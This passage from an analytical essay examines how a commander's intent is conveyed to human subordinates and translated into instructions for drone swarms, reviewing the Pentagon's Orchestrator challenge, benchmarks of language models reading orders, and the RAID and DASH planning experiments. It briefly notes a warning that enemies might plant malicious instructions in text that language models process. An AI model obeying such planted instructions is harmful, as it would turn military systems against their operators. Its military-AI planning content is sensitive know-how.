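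Each battalion commander first described how he expected his company commanders to react to certain surprises. The company commanders then faced the same surprises and thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his own. Former battalion commanders with no connection to the units also watched and commented.

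Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 responses, or 53%, matched their intent. The researchers then excluded six of these matches, leaving 11, or 34% of all episodes. In three of the six, the company commander had stayed in place because he misread the information he had, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

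The officers who succeeded first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. Some also made tactical errors. For example, one planned a move his unit could not have completed in time. A few would not act until they had more information, while others received information about the enemy and did not use it. Some stuck to their assigned task even though a major event nearby had put the battalion's objective at risk. The captain at the bridge would have made the same mistake if he had stayed on Hill 210.

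Referring to the intent more often might help officers make better decisions, but the study cannot show that it does. Better officers may both refer to the intent more and make better decisions for other reasons.

The 34% figure may also understate how often subordinates acted within their commander's intent. Keith Stewart, who reviewed research on intent for Stouffer and Farley's collection, objects that the study appears to have measured whether a subordinate chose the action his commander expected. A subordinate can choose a different action and still be within the commander's intent, and commanders give subordinates freedom so that they can do this. The objection seems right, and the measure fits badly with Shattuck and Woods's own argument that intent should set a range of acceptable solutions. The three loose matches seem to be cases of this kind. Counting them would raise the total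 to 14 of 32, or 44%, and some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected might also have served the commanders' purpose.

The sample is also small. If all 32 episodes were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 34% figure would run from about 20% to 52%. But each company commander supplied two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight, so the episodes were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Shattuck found no sign that officers who had served longer under their commander matched him better. This seems to count against Pigeau and McCann, but 16 officers are too few to settle the question.

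The study does support the more modest conclusion that an army should not assume subordinates have understood an intent just because they have read it and repeated it back. Professional soldiers working from written orders they had discussed, with no enemy shooting at them, still often disagreed about what to do next.

### Can officers learn to share an intent?

Leaders can prepare their subordinates for surprises by discussing them in advance. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a way to do this with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. They gave leaders a pocket-sized folding card to help them run short discussions during quiet moments in the field. The leader describes a situation, asks "what if" questions, and has subordinates explain their reasoning. The leader can then point out where that reasoning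 differs from his or her own.

The situations need not involve combat. In one example, a soldier comes back from leave and tells his leader that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with other men in a bar. The comrade has been having marital problems but is doing his job well. A written order would hardly cover this, so discussing it gives subordinates a chance to learn what their leader values.

In the study, teams of three to five people discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about the acting leader's intent. Subordinates' questionnaire answers also became closer to their leader's, and the teams' social and task-related cohesion increased. Participants rated the method's usefulness at 3.73 out of 5, although leaders varied a good deal in how well they ran the discussion.

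These results are encouraging but do not show that the card itself works. The study compared the same people before and after the session and had no control group. The researchers had put many participants into teams at random, and strangers may well feel closer and agree more after an hour of talking about almost anything. The study also measured agreement on a questionnaire, not decisions under pressure. A better test would give half the teams an ordinary discussion instead of the card, then confront all the teams with Shattuck's kind of surprise.

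### Does live data encourage micromanagement?

Moltke could not watch his subordinates' battles as they happened, but a modern general often can. *Mission Command*, a research guide from the U.S. Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), describes several papers by officers who fear that this will undermine command by intent. Major Salvatore Corrado argued in 2025 that senior leaders feel compelled to step in when they see a subordinate depart even slightly from what they expected. Subordinates then stop trusting their superiors and get out of the habit of deciding for themselves.

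Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that senior commanders have less reason to delegate if AI gives every level of command the same information at the same time. Captain Esther Yoon worries that networks connecting every aircraft and vehicle to one operations centre spread responsibility across a large staff, which makes individuals less willing to take risks.

Shattuck and Woods explain why such intervention can do harm even when the senior commander is right about the detail. A commander who tries to run one company's battle has less attention for the other companies and for the larger goal. When something unexpected happens, the commander also wants more information from the officers on the spot, just when they are busiest.

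Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues that the same data can also help subordinates, because a shared picture lets them act independently while still knowing what other units are doing. In the bridge example, the captain could have seen the neighbouring company's mortars on a screen instead of sending a runner. Captain Elizabeth McLamb thinks software could help subordinates compare possible plans quickly, but only if senior commanders resist centralising control and explicitly give subordinates the authority to choose.

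However, better tools do not guarantee better understanding. Stewart describes an experiment with American and Singaporean command teams, some with basic equipment and others with more sophisticated equipment. To test their grasp of the commander's intent and the situation, the researchers had them tell true statements from false ones. The researchers expected the teams with sophisticated equipment to do better, but the teams with basic equipment did. This was only one experiment and it did not measure micromanagement, but it is a reason to test the claim that more shared data brings more shared intent.

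Another reply is that the data will not always be available. Patterson warned in 1995 that electronic links might fail catastrophically and leave units to fight on their own. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, an article for U.S. Marines, likewise argues that commanders have a greater duty to issue clear intent when they are likely to lose communications. This risk is a strong argument for keeping mission command, but it doesn't stop a general from interfering while the link works. It also makes such interference more dangerous, because subordinates who have always waited for instructions will have had little practice deciding for themselves when the jamming starts.

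Jensen and Kwon argue that AI will add to mission command instead of replacing it, if the Army educates its leaders for it. They also expect soldiers to express intent to machines, which raises separate problems of translation. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin is more cautious. He argues that AI cannot replace the slow work of building trust, and that units should put chaos into their training.

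The case for changing habits is stronger than the case for withholding data. Patterson reports complaints that generals in the 1980s supervised too closely, when they had far less live information, so technology cannot be the only cause. Live data may also show a general a second column of tanks that the captain at the bridge cannot see and needs to know about. The general can pass on the report and still let the captain decide where to put the platoons, and exercises can teach both of them to work that way. They should also practise with the link cut, so that the captain gets used to acting on the intent alone.

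## How is a commander's intent turned into instructions for machines?

An unmanned vehicle usually can't fill the gaps in a statement of intent as a captain can, so a person or a program has to turn the intent into instructions the vehicle can execute. An operator can call up a prepared behaviour by name, write the order in a formal language, give goals and limits to a planning program, or speak normally and have a language model translate the order. Designers also combine these methods, often by having a language model fill in the planning program's inputs. Each method loses some information, usually part of the reason for the order.

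### Plays

A play is a named, pre-built group behaviour that an operator can call up and adjust. The idea comes from sports teams, which rehearse complicated moves so that one word can start them. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based a general account of delegation to machines on this idea, arguing that the person and the machine should share a hierarchical model of tasks. For example, "block a road" might contain "watch the road" and "occupy firing positions", each of which would contain smaller tasks. The operator can call the whole play with its standard settings or decide details such as which vehicle goes where.

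An operator can also set a goal, dictate a plan or rule something out, and the machine should respond differently to each. A machine given a plan should follow it or report that it can't, while one given only a goal may choose how to reach it. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that such systems should aim for all the flexibility that a human supervisor has.

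To guard the river crossing, an operator might call the play "block road", tap Hill 210 on a map and enter 0400. This takes a few seconds, and an operator who has practised the play knows roughly what the vehicles will do. But the play's designer had to guess the situation in advance. The operator can probably enter the place, the time and the number of vehicles, but not the purpose. If no play fits, the operator has to assemble one or steer the vehicles by hand, perhaps with tanks already on the way.

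### Orders with a grammar

A formal order language has a fixed vocabulary and grammar, so a computer can interpret an order without ambiguity. Simple versions record who should do what, where, when and why. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, a 2007 conference paper, argued that a language with a proper grammar could express everything a commander wants done, while the databases allied armies use to exchange information could not.

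The paper borrowed two tests from linguistics. A sentence is complete if it has everything its verb requires, and coherent if it has nothing the verb can't take. "Block" requires a unit to do the blocking, an enemy and a place, so a computer could reject an order that left out the place before anyone acted on it. In a simplified form of such a language, the order for the hill might read:

> **Block** | by: company | against: enemy tanks | at: Hill 210 | start: 0400 | end: when *crossing* is complete | why: to enable *crossing*

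The last entry includes more than most plays would. It links the blocking to the crossing, so a program could work out that the blocking has no point once the crossing is over. It does not explain how tanks endanger the crossing. The writer could add that the tanks might fire on the bridge, and that the bridge has to survive for the supply trucks, but will stop adding reasons at some point.

The level of detail also depends on who receives the order. A company can act on this one as written, but robots that cannot plan need a separate task for each vehicle. Someone also has to write all of this in the formal language, probably through forms and menus, which is slow for a soldier in a fight.

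### Goals, limits and weights

A planning program takes a goal, some limits and a way of scoring plans, and searches for the plan with the best score. At the bridge, the score might be a cost to minimise:

> cost = *a* × risk + *b* × losses

Here risk is the chance, in percentage points, that enemy tanks fire on the bridge, losses are the number of unmanned vehicles destroyed, and *a* and *b* are weights. If both weights are 1, a plan with a 10% risk and no losses has a weighted total of 10, while a plan with a 5% risk and six losses has a total of 11. The program chooses the first plan because its total is lower. A commander who would give up six cheap vehicles to halve the danger to a brigade gets the wrong plan. If *a* is 2, the totals are 20 and 16, and the program chooses the second. The battalion commander's order doesn't specify how many vehicles a given reduction in risk is worth,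 so whoever sets the weights has to invent a figure.

Hard limits, such as "do not damage the bridge", don't have to be weighed against other goals. But if no plan satisfies every limit, the program can't choose a plan unless someone has decided in advance which limit to relax.

Goals can also describe what must stay true over time. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with a logic called ATL, which can state that a group has a way to bring something about whatever everyone else does. The purpose of the bridge order would look roughly like this, with U standing for "until":

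> ⟨⟨brigade, vehicles⟩⟩ (no tank in range of the bridge **U** brigade across)

This formula captures the purpose well. It leaves out Hill 210, so a planner can abandon the hill if the tanks take another route. It also rules out destroying the bridge during the crossing, because the brigade has to get across eventually. But it requires nothing after the brigade has crossed, so a planner could then destroy the bridge while the supply trucks are still waiting to cross.

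### Translation by language model

Speech is much easier for the operator. Research on it predates the current language models, and Strachan's *Team Players* describes several systems. The U.S. Army's JUDI used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier meant. OceanChat converts spoken or written instructions into plans for underwater vehicles, and the company Primordial Labs makes a voice interface for unmanned systems. Strachan also warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, that small differences in phrasing can change the meaning, and that an enemy might insert malicious instructions into the text the models process.

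Language models are appealing partly because they might turn the same sentence into tasks for different machines. According to *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), drone swarm software is usually tied to one application and takes a lot of engineering to adapt to new aircraft or missions. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) proposes using a model to infer a rescuer's intention from voice and gestures and break it into tasks for a swarm.

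*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for spacecraft rendezvous, uses its language model more cautiously. The model fills in only the parts of a mission that the operator specified. A planner fills in the rest and isn't allowed to change what the operator asked for. This seems sensible, because engineers can inspect a planner's rules more easily than a language model's assumptions. But the operator may still not know how the planner filled the gaps.

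For longer orders, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) suggests extracting the purpose, constraints, tasks and end state from the text of an operation order. One sample constraint is a river flowing from east to west. A staff officer sees at once that the river limits where vehicles can cross, but planning software needs the crossing points and what each can carry before it can apply the constraint.

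### The river-crossing order as a set of instructions

Suppose the battalion commander gives the job on Hill 210 to four armed ground vehicles and four scout drones instead of a company, with the captain as their operator. A reasonable translation of the order might look like this:

| | Instruction | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Two ground vehicles hold Hill 210 from 0400 | Task |
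| | Two ground vehicles wait 1 km from the bridge | Method, except the distance |
| | Four drones watch the north road | Added |
| **Limits** | Fire only at tanks on the north road, and only with the captain's approval | Added |
| | Do not damage the bridge | End state |
| | Stay out of the neighbouring company's area | Added |
| **Priorities** | 1. Keep tanks at least 3 km from the bridge | Purpose, except the distance |
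| | 2. Stop tanks as far from the river as possible | Method |
| | 3. Save vehicles and ammunition | Added |
| **Stopping conditions** | Stop when headquarters reports the brigade across | Task |
| | If the radio link fails, hold position and do not fire | Added |

Seven of the eleven lines add something the battalion commander did not write. A captain commanding a company of human soldiers would make similar additions, mostly without noticing, and could drop any that stopped making sense.

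Suppose the ground vehicles find mines across the only track up the hill at 0330. If the software treats the hill as the goal, it will look for another way up and then give up, whereas software that treats the purpose as the goal can look for another place from which to stop the tanks. A farm beside the road has a good view, but a family may be living there. A ridge to the west belongs to the neighbouring company, whose mortars might fire on it. The vehicles could also block the road by blowing a crater in it, but the supply trucks might need the road in the morning.

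The order leaves out what the machine would need to choose well: the hill matters only for its view of the road, the road has to stay usable for friendly trucks, the family's safety counts for more than a good firing position, and neighbours need a warning before anyone moves onto their ground. The limits themselves could also do harm. If the tanks came down the forest track instead, as they did in the human company's case, the vehicles could not fire at them, even with the captain watching and ready to approve.

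The other surprise is that the brigade finishes crossing two hours early. Headquarters reports it, which triggers the stopping condition. The drones land and the ground vehicles switch off where they stand, although the supply trucks have not crossed yet and nothing is watching the north road. The stopping condition came from the task, but the end state also required a bridge that could carry trucks and a force ready to follow. The instructions would need to specify that protecting the bridge still matters after the task is over, and define "ready" as charged, gathered near the bridge and out of the trucks' way.

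An engineer could add a line for each of these cases, but only after thinking of them. The software could instead ask the captain whenever events depart from the plan, but this requires a working radio. Shattuck's study showed that human officers are an imperfect standard too. A useful test would give officers and orchestrators the same order and the same surprises, and have the commander judge both.

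### The Orchestrator challenge

An orchestrator is software that turns a person's order into coordinated tasks for many unmanned vehicles. The U.S. Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's link to technology companies) opened a competition to build one on 13 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for software that could take a commander's intent from voice, text or touch and have machines carry it out.

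Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that the Pentagon wants swarms because American commanders can't spare the troops to fly drones with one operator each, as Ukrainian units do. Earlier American trials had used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, or aircraft in choreographed ones.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list is similar to the table above. It doesn't include purpose, although a desired effect may cover part of it.

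Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives more of the requirements. The software had to interpret orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which is a matter of geometry. Another sample order was for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is much harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a threat and how the vehicles should respond. The software also had to work with an intermittent radio link, and might eventually have to run without access to remote servers. To prevent "false assumptions of control", it had to give operators a realistic picture of what the link and the vehicles were doing. This last requirement is useful because a captain who believes the vehicles on the hill are waiting for approval needs to know if they have lost contact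 and are following their fallback rule.

Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready within ten days for the first sprint, or round of testing. Harder sprints would follow over about six months, and any company that failed one would be eliminated. DroneDJ (2026) describes five phases, which start with software alone and end with live demonstrations. The later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and, in the Pentagon's phrase, "launch to termination".

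Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI among the competitors. Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

OpenAI joined a US drone swarm trial as a partner of companies the Pentagon had selected. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said that its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. A later Bloomberg report, carried by ArcaMax, placed this work in the "mission control" part of Applied Intuition's bid. Some defence officials also wanted to limit generative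 AI to translation, according to The Decoder.

The limit usefully keeps a language model from steering a drone or picking a target directly, but it does less to keep the model away from decisions about force. If an operator says "stop anything that threatens the bridge", the model has to turn "threatens" into a rule, and the weapons software will apply that rule as written. A mistranslation can do as much damage as a fault in a later component, and it may be harder to notice because every later component works correctly.

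Accounts differ over who chose the targets in a separate Pentagon experiment on 8 January. Breaking Defense describes a video in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but the company that supplied the software said a human operator had designated the targets.

The Orchestrator challenge has lasted longer than the six months first planned. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme, as reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, so outsiders can't yet tell how often any competitor's software misread an order.

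### How accurately do language models read orders?

The best recent data cover the step before translation, which is working out what an order requires. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and defines the problem before proposing a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence reports and the commander's guidance. Each model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words on each crisis, and another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

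The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that had to be assembled from several facts, and 33% for judgements that had to be inferred. The models did fairly well on constraints (72%) and on the higher commander's mission and intent (66%). They did worst on the information a commander would need before making a decision (31%) and on the points at which decisions would arise (38%).

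These weaknesses are worrying for anyone who wants a machine to cope with surprises. The mined track and the early finish both require the machine to infer what the order leaves out and to plan for choices that might come up.

About 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. The model cited the table three times but wrote "willing regional partners" instead of naming them. A reader could easily miss that omission, but a program could not send messages to the partners without their names. The requirements also listed specific mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the average brief contained about four of them.

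No planners wrote briefs of their own, so the study can't show how the models compare with a human staff, and 62% does not mean 62% of what a good officer would achieve. The four experts who checked the grading agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The computer grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. The pattern in the scores is more informative than their level, since every model did better on stated facts than on inferences. Having the models reason more did not reliably help.

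Studies that follow an order through to machine tasks are smaller. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) used language models to turn battlefield commands into missions for networked devices and checked the missions against policy. For the command "send a drone to monitor the north gate", success meant reaching the gate while keeping the checkpoints covered. The command does not mention checkpoints, so the test includes at least one unstated purpose, although that purpose was already written down as a policy.

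Gemma-2B, a small model, had the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of cases that should be flagged that are). The other models had lower recall, which the paper takes to mean they were more likely to let incomplete missions through. That is correct only if the models were flagging failures. If they were flagging successful missions, low recall means they wrongly rejected good ones, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous.

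Translations are generally hard to score because two correct versions may use different words. The temporal logic study counts exact matches first, then has another language model judge whether the remaining answers mean the same thing. *OrbitTAMP* avoids this problem by constructing a mission, writing down the correct answer, and then generating a command from it with a template. It used this method to make three sets of 100 commands, one of which had unfamiliar sentence structures. Every command has a definite right answer, which makes the test fair but also easier than interpreting orders in war. A tired commander may give an order that has no single right answer, and the best response may be to ask for clarification.

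### Checking the translation before anyone moves

In a read-back, whoever receives an order repeats it so that the sender can catch mistakes. Over a radio, the usual danger is a misheard word, but an orchestrator may get the words right and still add something wrong to the order. If the software repeated "block the north road at Hill 210 from 0400", the captain would agree without learning about the rule it had added, which forbids firing on the forest track.

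A read-back of everything would be no better, because the captain would have to study every setting for eight vehicles. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people work if they have to know everything it is doing and why. What the machine reports should depend on what they delegated. For the bridge order, that suggests leaving out most of what the captain said and listing what the translator added, such as the 3 km distance and the rule for a lost link. The captain could read five or six lines in under a minute and strike out any that were wrong.

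But a read-back cannot list a consideration that the translator missed, and omissions were the most common failure in *MA-Bench*. A fixed checklist would help, because an omission would leave an empty line that is easy to see. For every order, the software could show what it had decided about civilians, neighbouring units, roads and bridges, what to do if the link is lost, and what to do when the task is finished.

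Simulation can expose mistakes that look harmless on a list. The captain could see on the screen that the drones land while the supply trucks are still queuing, and change the stopping condition. But which mistakes appear depends on which cases are simulated. The *Architecture* paper describes a war game that tests several friendly plans against the enemy's most likely one. At the bridge, the enemy's most likely plan is to come down the north road at the expected time, and the flawed translation would pass that test. The captain would also have to try unlikely cases, such as a blocked track, a different route, an early finish and a dead radio.

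The captain can then correct the order in ordinary language and run it again. *COA-GPT* (2024), sponsored by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describes a similar process in which a language model proposes courses of action and revises them in conversation until a person selects one. Each correction may introduce a new mistake, so the captain should repeat the earlier tests after every change. There is probably time for that before 0400, but an operator who has to change the order at 0600, with tanks already in the forest, may have time only for the read-back.

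## How well can machines predict a battle and plan for it?

A simulation can expose a bad plan only if it predicts the battle reasonably well. Commanders need to predict what the enemy will do, how a plan will turn out, and what their own machines will do. At the river crossing, the captain wants to know whether the tanks will come by the north road or the forest track, whether four armed vehicles can stop them, and whether those vehicles will hold their fire if jamming cuts the radio link.

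A program can be good at one of these predictions and bad at another. For example, it might correctly predict the tanks' route but overestimate the vehicles' chance of stopping them. The tests described below cover predictions about the enemy and the plan. There is much less evidence on how well programs predict how the machines will perform.

### RAID and Deep Green

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) to see whether software could predict an enemy's moves during a battle in a city. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, classify RAID's forecasts as projection, the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. One part of the software predicted where enemy teams would go and what they wanted, while another looked for deception. The enemy's best move depends on what the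 friendly side does, so RAID had to work out good moves for both sides, and it recommended the friendly ones to the commander.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005 that compared RAID with a human staff. A commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought simulated battles of about two hours against 20 insurgent teams controlled by five experienced wargamers. The commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with advice from four experienced staff and once with advice from RAID. The wargamers did not know which was advising the commander, and said afterwards that they could not tell.

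The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would still win at least 11 pairs by chance about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81%, below the 95% researchers usually want. The results are decent evidence that RAID could do the work of four people at this task, but weak evidence that it did the work better.

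RAID had a clearer lead in predicting movement. On average, the staff's predictions of enemy teams' positions were off by twice the distance that RAID's were, and in some battles RAID placed 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. It also detected demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. In one battle it labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly, so the commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. Deception was harder for both to detect. RAID identified four of the wargamers' nine attempted feints, and the staff identified three.

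However, both sides in these battles knew the location, strength and movements of every unit, as in chess, and RAID looked only 30 minutes ahead. The commanders also had to follow its general recommendations so that the scores would reflect its advice. The experiments therefore don't show how well commanders would have done if they had been free to reject that advice.

DARPA later made the problem harder. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe battles in which the friendly side might start with accurate information on only about 20% of the enemy. They explain that the tests compared the program with a human staff because the size of its errors depends partly on how well the enemy hides, so a crafty opponent can make good software look bad. Comparing the program with people who face the same opponent removes much of this problem, although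 the result then depends on which people the testers choose.

Another DARPA programme, Deep Green, focused on predicting how plans might turn out. According to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), it was meant to infer a commander's intent from sketches and speech, generate options for every side, and predict the likelihood of many possible futures. During the operation, it would detect when the plan was going wrong and prepare new options before the commander needed them.

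The number of possible battles grows very quickly with each decision. If each side has three options at each of five decision points, there are nine combinations at each point, which makes 9⁵, or 59,049, possible battles. A planning program has to ignore most of them, and deciding which to ignore is itself a prediction. At the bridge, a program that dropped unlikely enemy moves early would probably drop the forest track.

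### The DASH experiments of 2025

The most publicised recent tests are the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software developers build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The developers and battle managers test the tools together on simulated problems. Each sprint in 2025 covered one small part of a battle manager's job.

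DASH 1 took place in Las Vegas in the spring of 2025, with American and Canadian operators. Edwards (2025) explains in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that it tested a function called "perceived actionable entity", which roughly means recognising something the force could act on and suggesting possible actions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team responsible, said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. This is a sponsor's general judgement, which is hard to assess without measurements.

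In DASH 2, which followed in the summer, six industry teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance". One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and officials said a single adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this to over 90%.

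Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave less flattering details in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said an algorithm generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. That is about three times as many options, so the official figure of 30 times probably counts output over a longer period. Claude also said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable"; for example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy.

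The headline's word, "hallucinations", doesn't fit Claude's example very well. A language model hallucinates when it invents something, such as a missile that doesn't exist, but the tool in the example chose a real weapon and left out a fact that made the weapon useless. Omissions, which were also the main failure in *MA-Bench*, are harder to spot than inventions because everything on the page is true.

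DASH 3, in September 2025, tested the planning of whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might include the route, refuelling, jamming, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. Seven teams again supplied tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that machines generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

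Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, said his team had not observed any hallucinations. But the result doesn't show that the tools would now avoid the mistake with the cloud, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers added it by hand, telling participants about scripted events such as a closed airfield or a delay.

### Was the comparison fair?

The figures of 97% and 48% compare the best machine with typical people. Choosing the best of several tools after the test makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 90% of the time, and graders checked 30 plans from each. There would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 29 or more out of 30, or about 97%. Luck can't explain the whole gap, but it could raise the winning tool's score by several points. The best human crew might also have done much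 better than 48%.

Ohlund volunteered other reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately included problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants had also read about 20 pages of new material, including spreadsheets of weapons data. Under time pressure they forgot or misremembered some of it, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

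The machines had received the same material, but the winning tool had extra help from its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for the software. In a war, someone would have to do this every time the situation changed, and the comparison of 19 minutes with one minute does not include that work.

People forget things under stress, and a commander in a new kind of war would also face unfamiliar problems. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that software can help people who have to plan quickly with facts they have only just read, but much weaker evidence that it can help an experienced staff plan the kind of operation it has trained for. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry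 out.

The Air Force, which hoped to adopt the technology, also designed the tests, graded the plans and announced the results. A more convincing test would name the tool in advance and include experienced planners from each service, some of them using the tool. The graders would come from outside the programme and would not know which plans a machine had written.

A viable plan is one the force could carry out, but many viable plans lose battles. RAID's testers pitted its recommendations against people who were trying to win, whereas the DASH 3 percentages record what graders thought of the plans before a battle. Even a perfect score would therefore show little about how well the software predicts what would happen in the battle.

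### One reviewer and thirty plans

Claude and Ohlund both expect a person to check the machine's plans and make the final decision. That becomes harder as the number of plans grows. Suppose a tool produces 30 plans, each with a 97% chance of being viable, and that their flaws are independent. The chance that all 30 are viable is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so there is about a 60% chance that at least one is not viable.

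This wouldn't matter much if the commander picked a plan at random, because the chance of picking a bad one would still be 3%. But commanders want the best plan, and a flaw can make a plan look better. A route that ignores the need to refuel will seem faster than routes that allow for it. In the worst case, where a bad plan always looks the most attractive, the chance that the top plan is bad is the same as the chance that the list contains a bad one at all:

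| Plans generated | Chance that at least one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 100 | 95% |

Real flaws won't always make an option look attractive, so the true risk lies somewhere between 3% and these figures. Still, generating more options can make a tool's top recommendation less reliable, even when the options' average quality stays the same.

The flaws probably won't be independent either. If a tool has no weather data, it may recommend infrared weapons in every plan for a cloudy day. At the extreme, one missing fact would spoil either all 30 plans or none, with a 3% chance of spoiling them all. Comparing the plans wouldn't reveal a mistake they all share, so the reviewer would have to check the tool's data and assumptions.

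The reviewer also has little time. In DASH 3 the machine saved about 18 minutes. If the reviewer spends all of that time on 30 plans, each gets about 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to trace a bomber's route and check its fuel. The reviewer would do better to spend a few minutes on the assumptions the plans share and then examine two or three promising plans closely.

The reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a flaw. People like those whose own plans were viable 48% of the time would be checking the machine's. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but an operator who knows nothing about electronic warfare may not notice that the jamming in a plan wouldn't work. A system's good record can't replace this knowledge. The military ethicist Anthony Pfaff argues that past reliability is weak evidence of the quality of the plan in front of the commander. Someone who has just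 approved 30 good plans may also not check the next one carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

One remedy is to divide the work. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined future headquarters where machines keep producing and adjusting plans as information arrives. Specialists in intelligence, firepower and supply examine the plans for risks in their own fields, and other staff check them against the mission's intent. A fictional sergeant corrects a plan by highlighting part of it and saying "fix that". People with the right knowledge would check each plan, but this would require many staff, and supporters of these tools often hope for smaller headquarters.

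### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the separate functions in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. One tool suggested what the force could do about a target, a second ranked the capabilities available for doing it, and a third built the rest of the plan around the best matches. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

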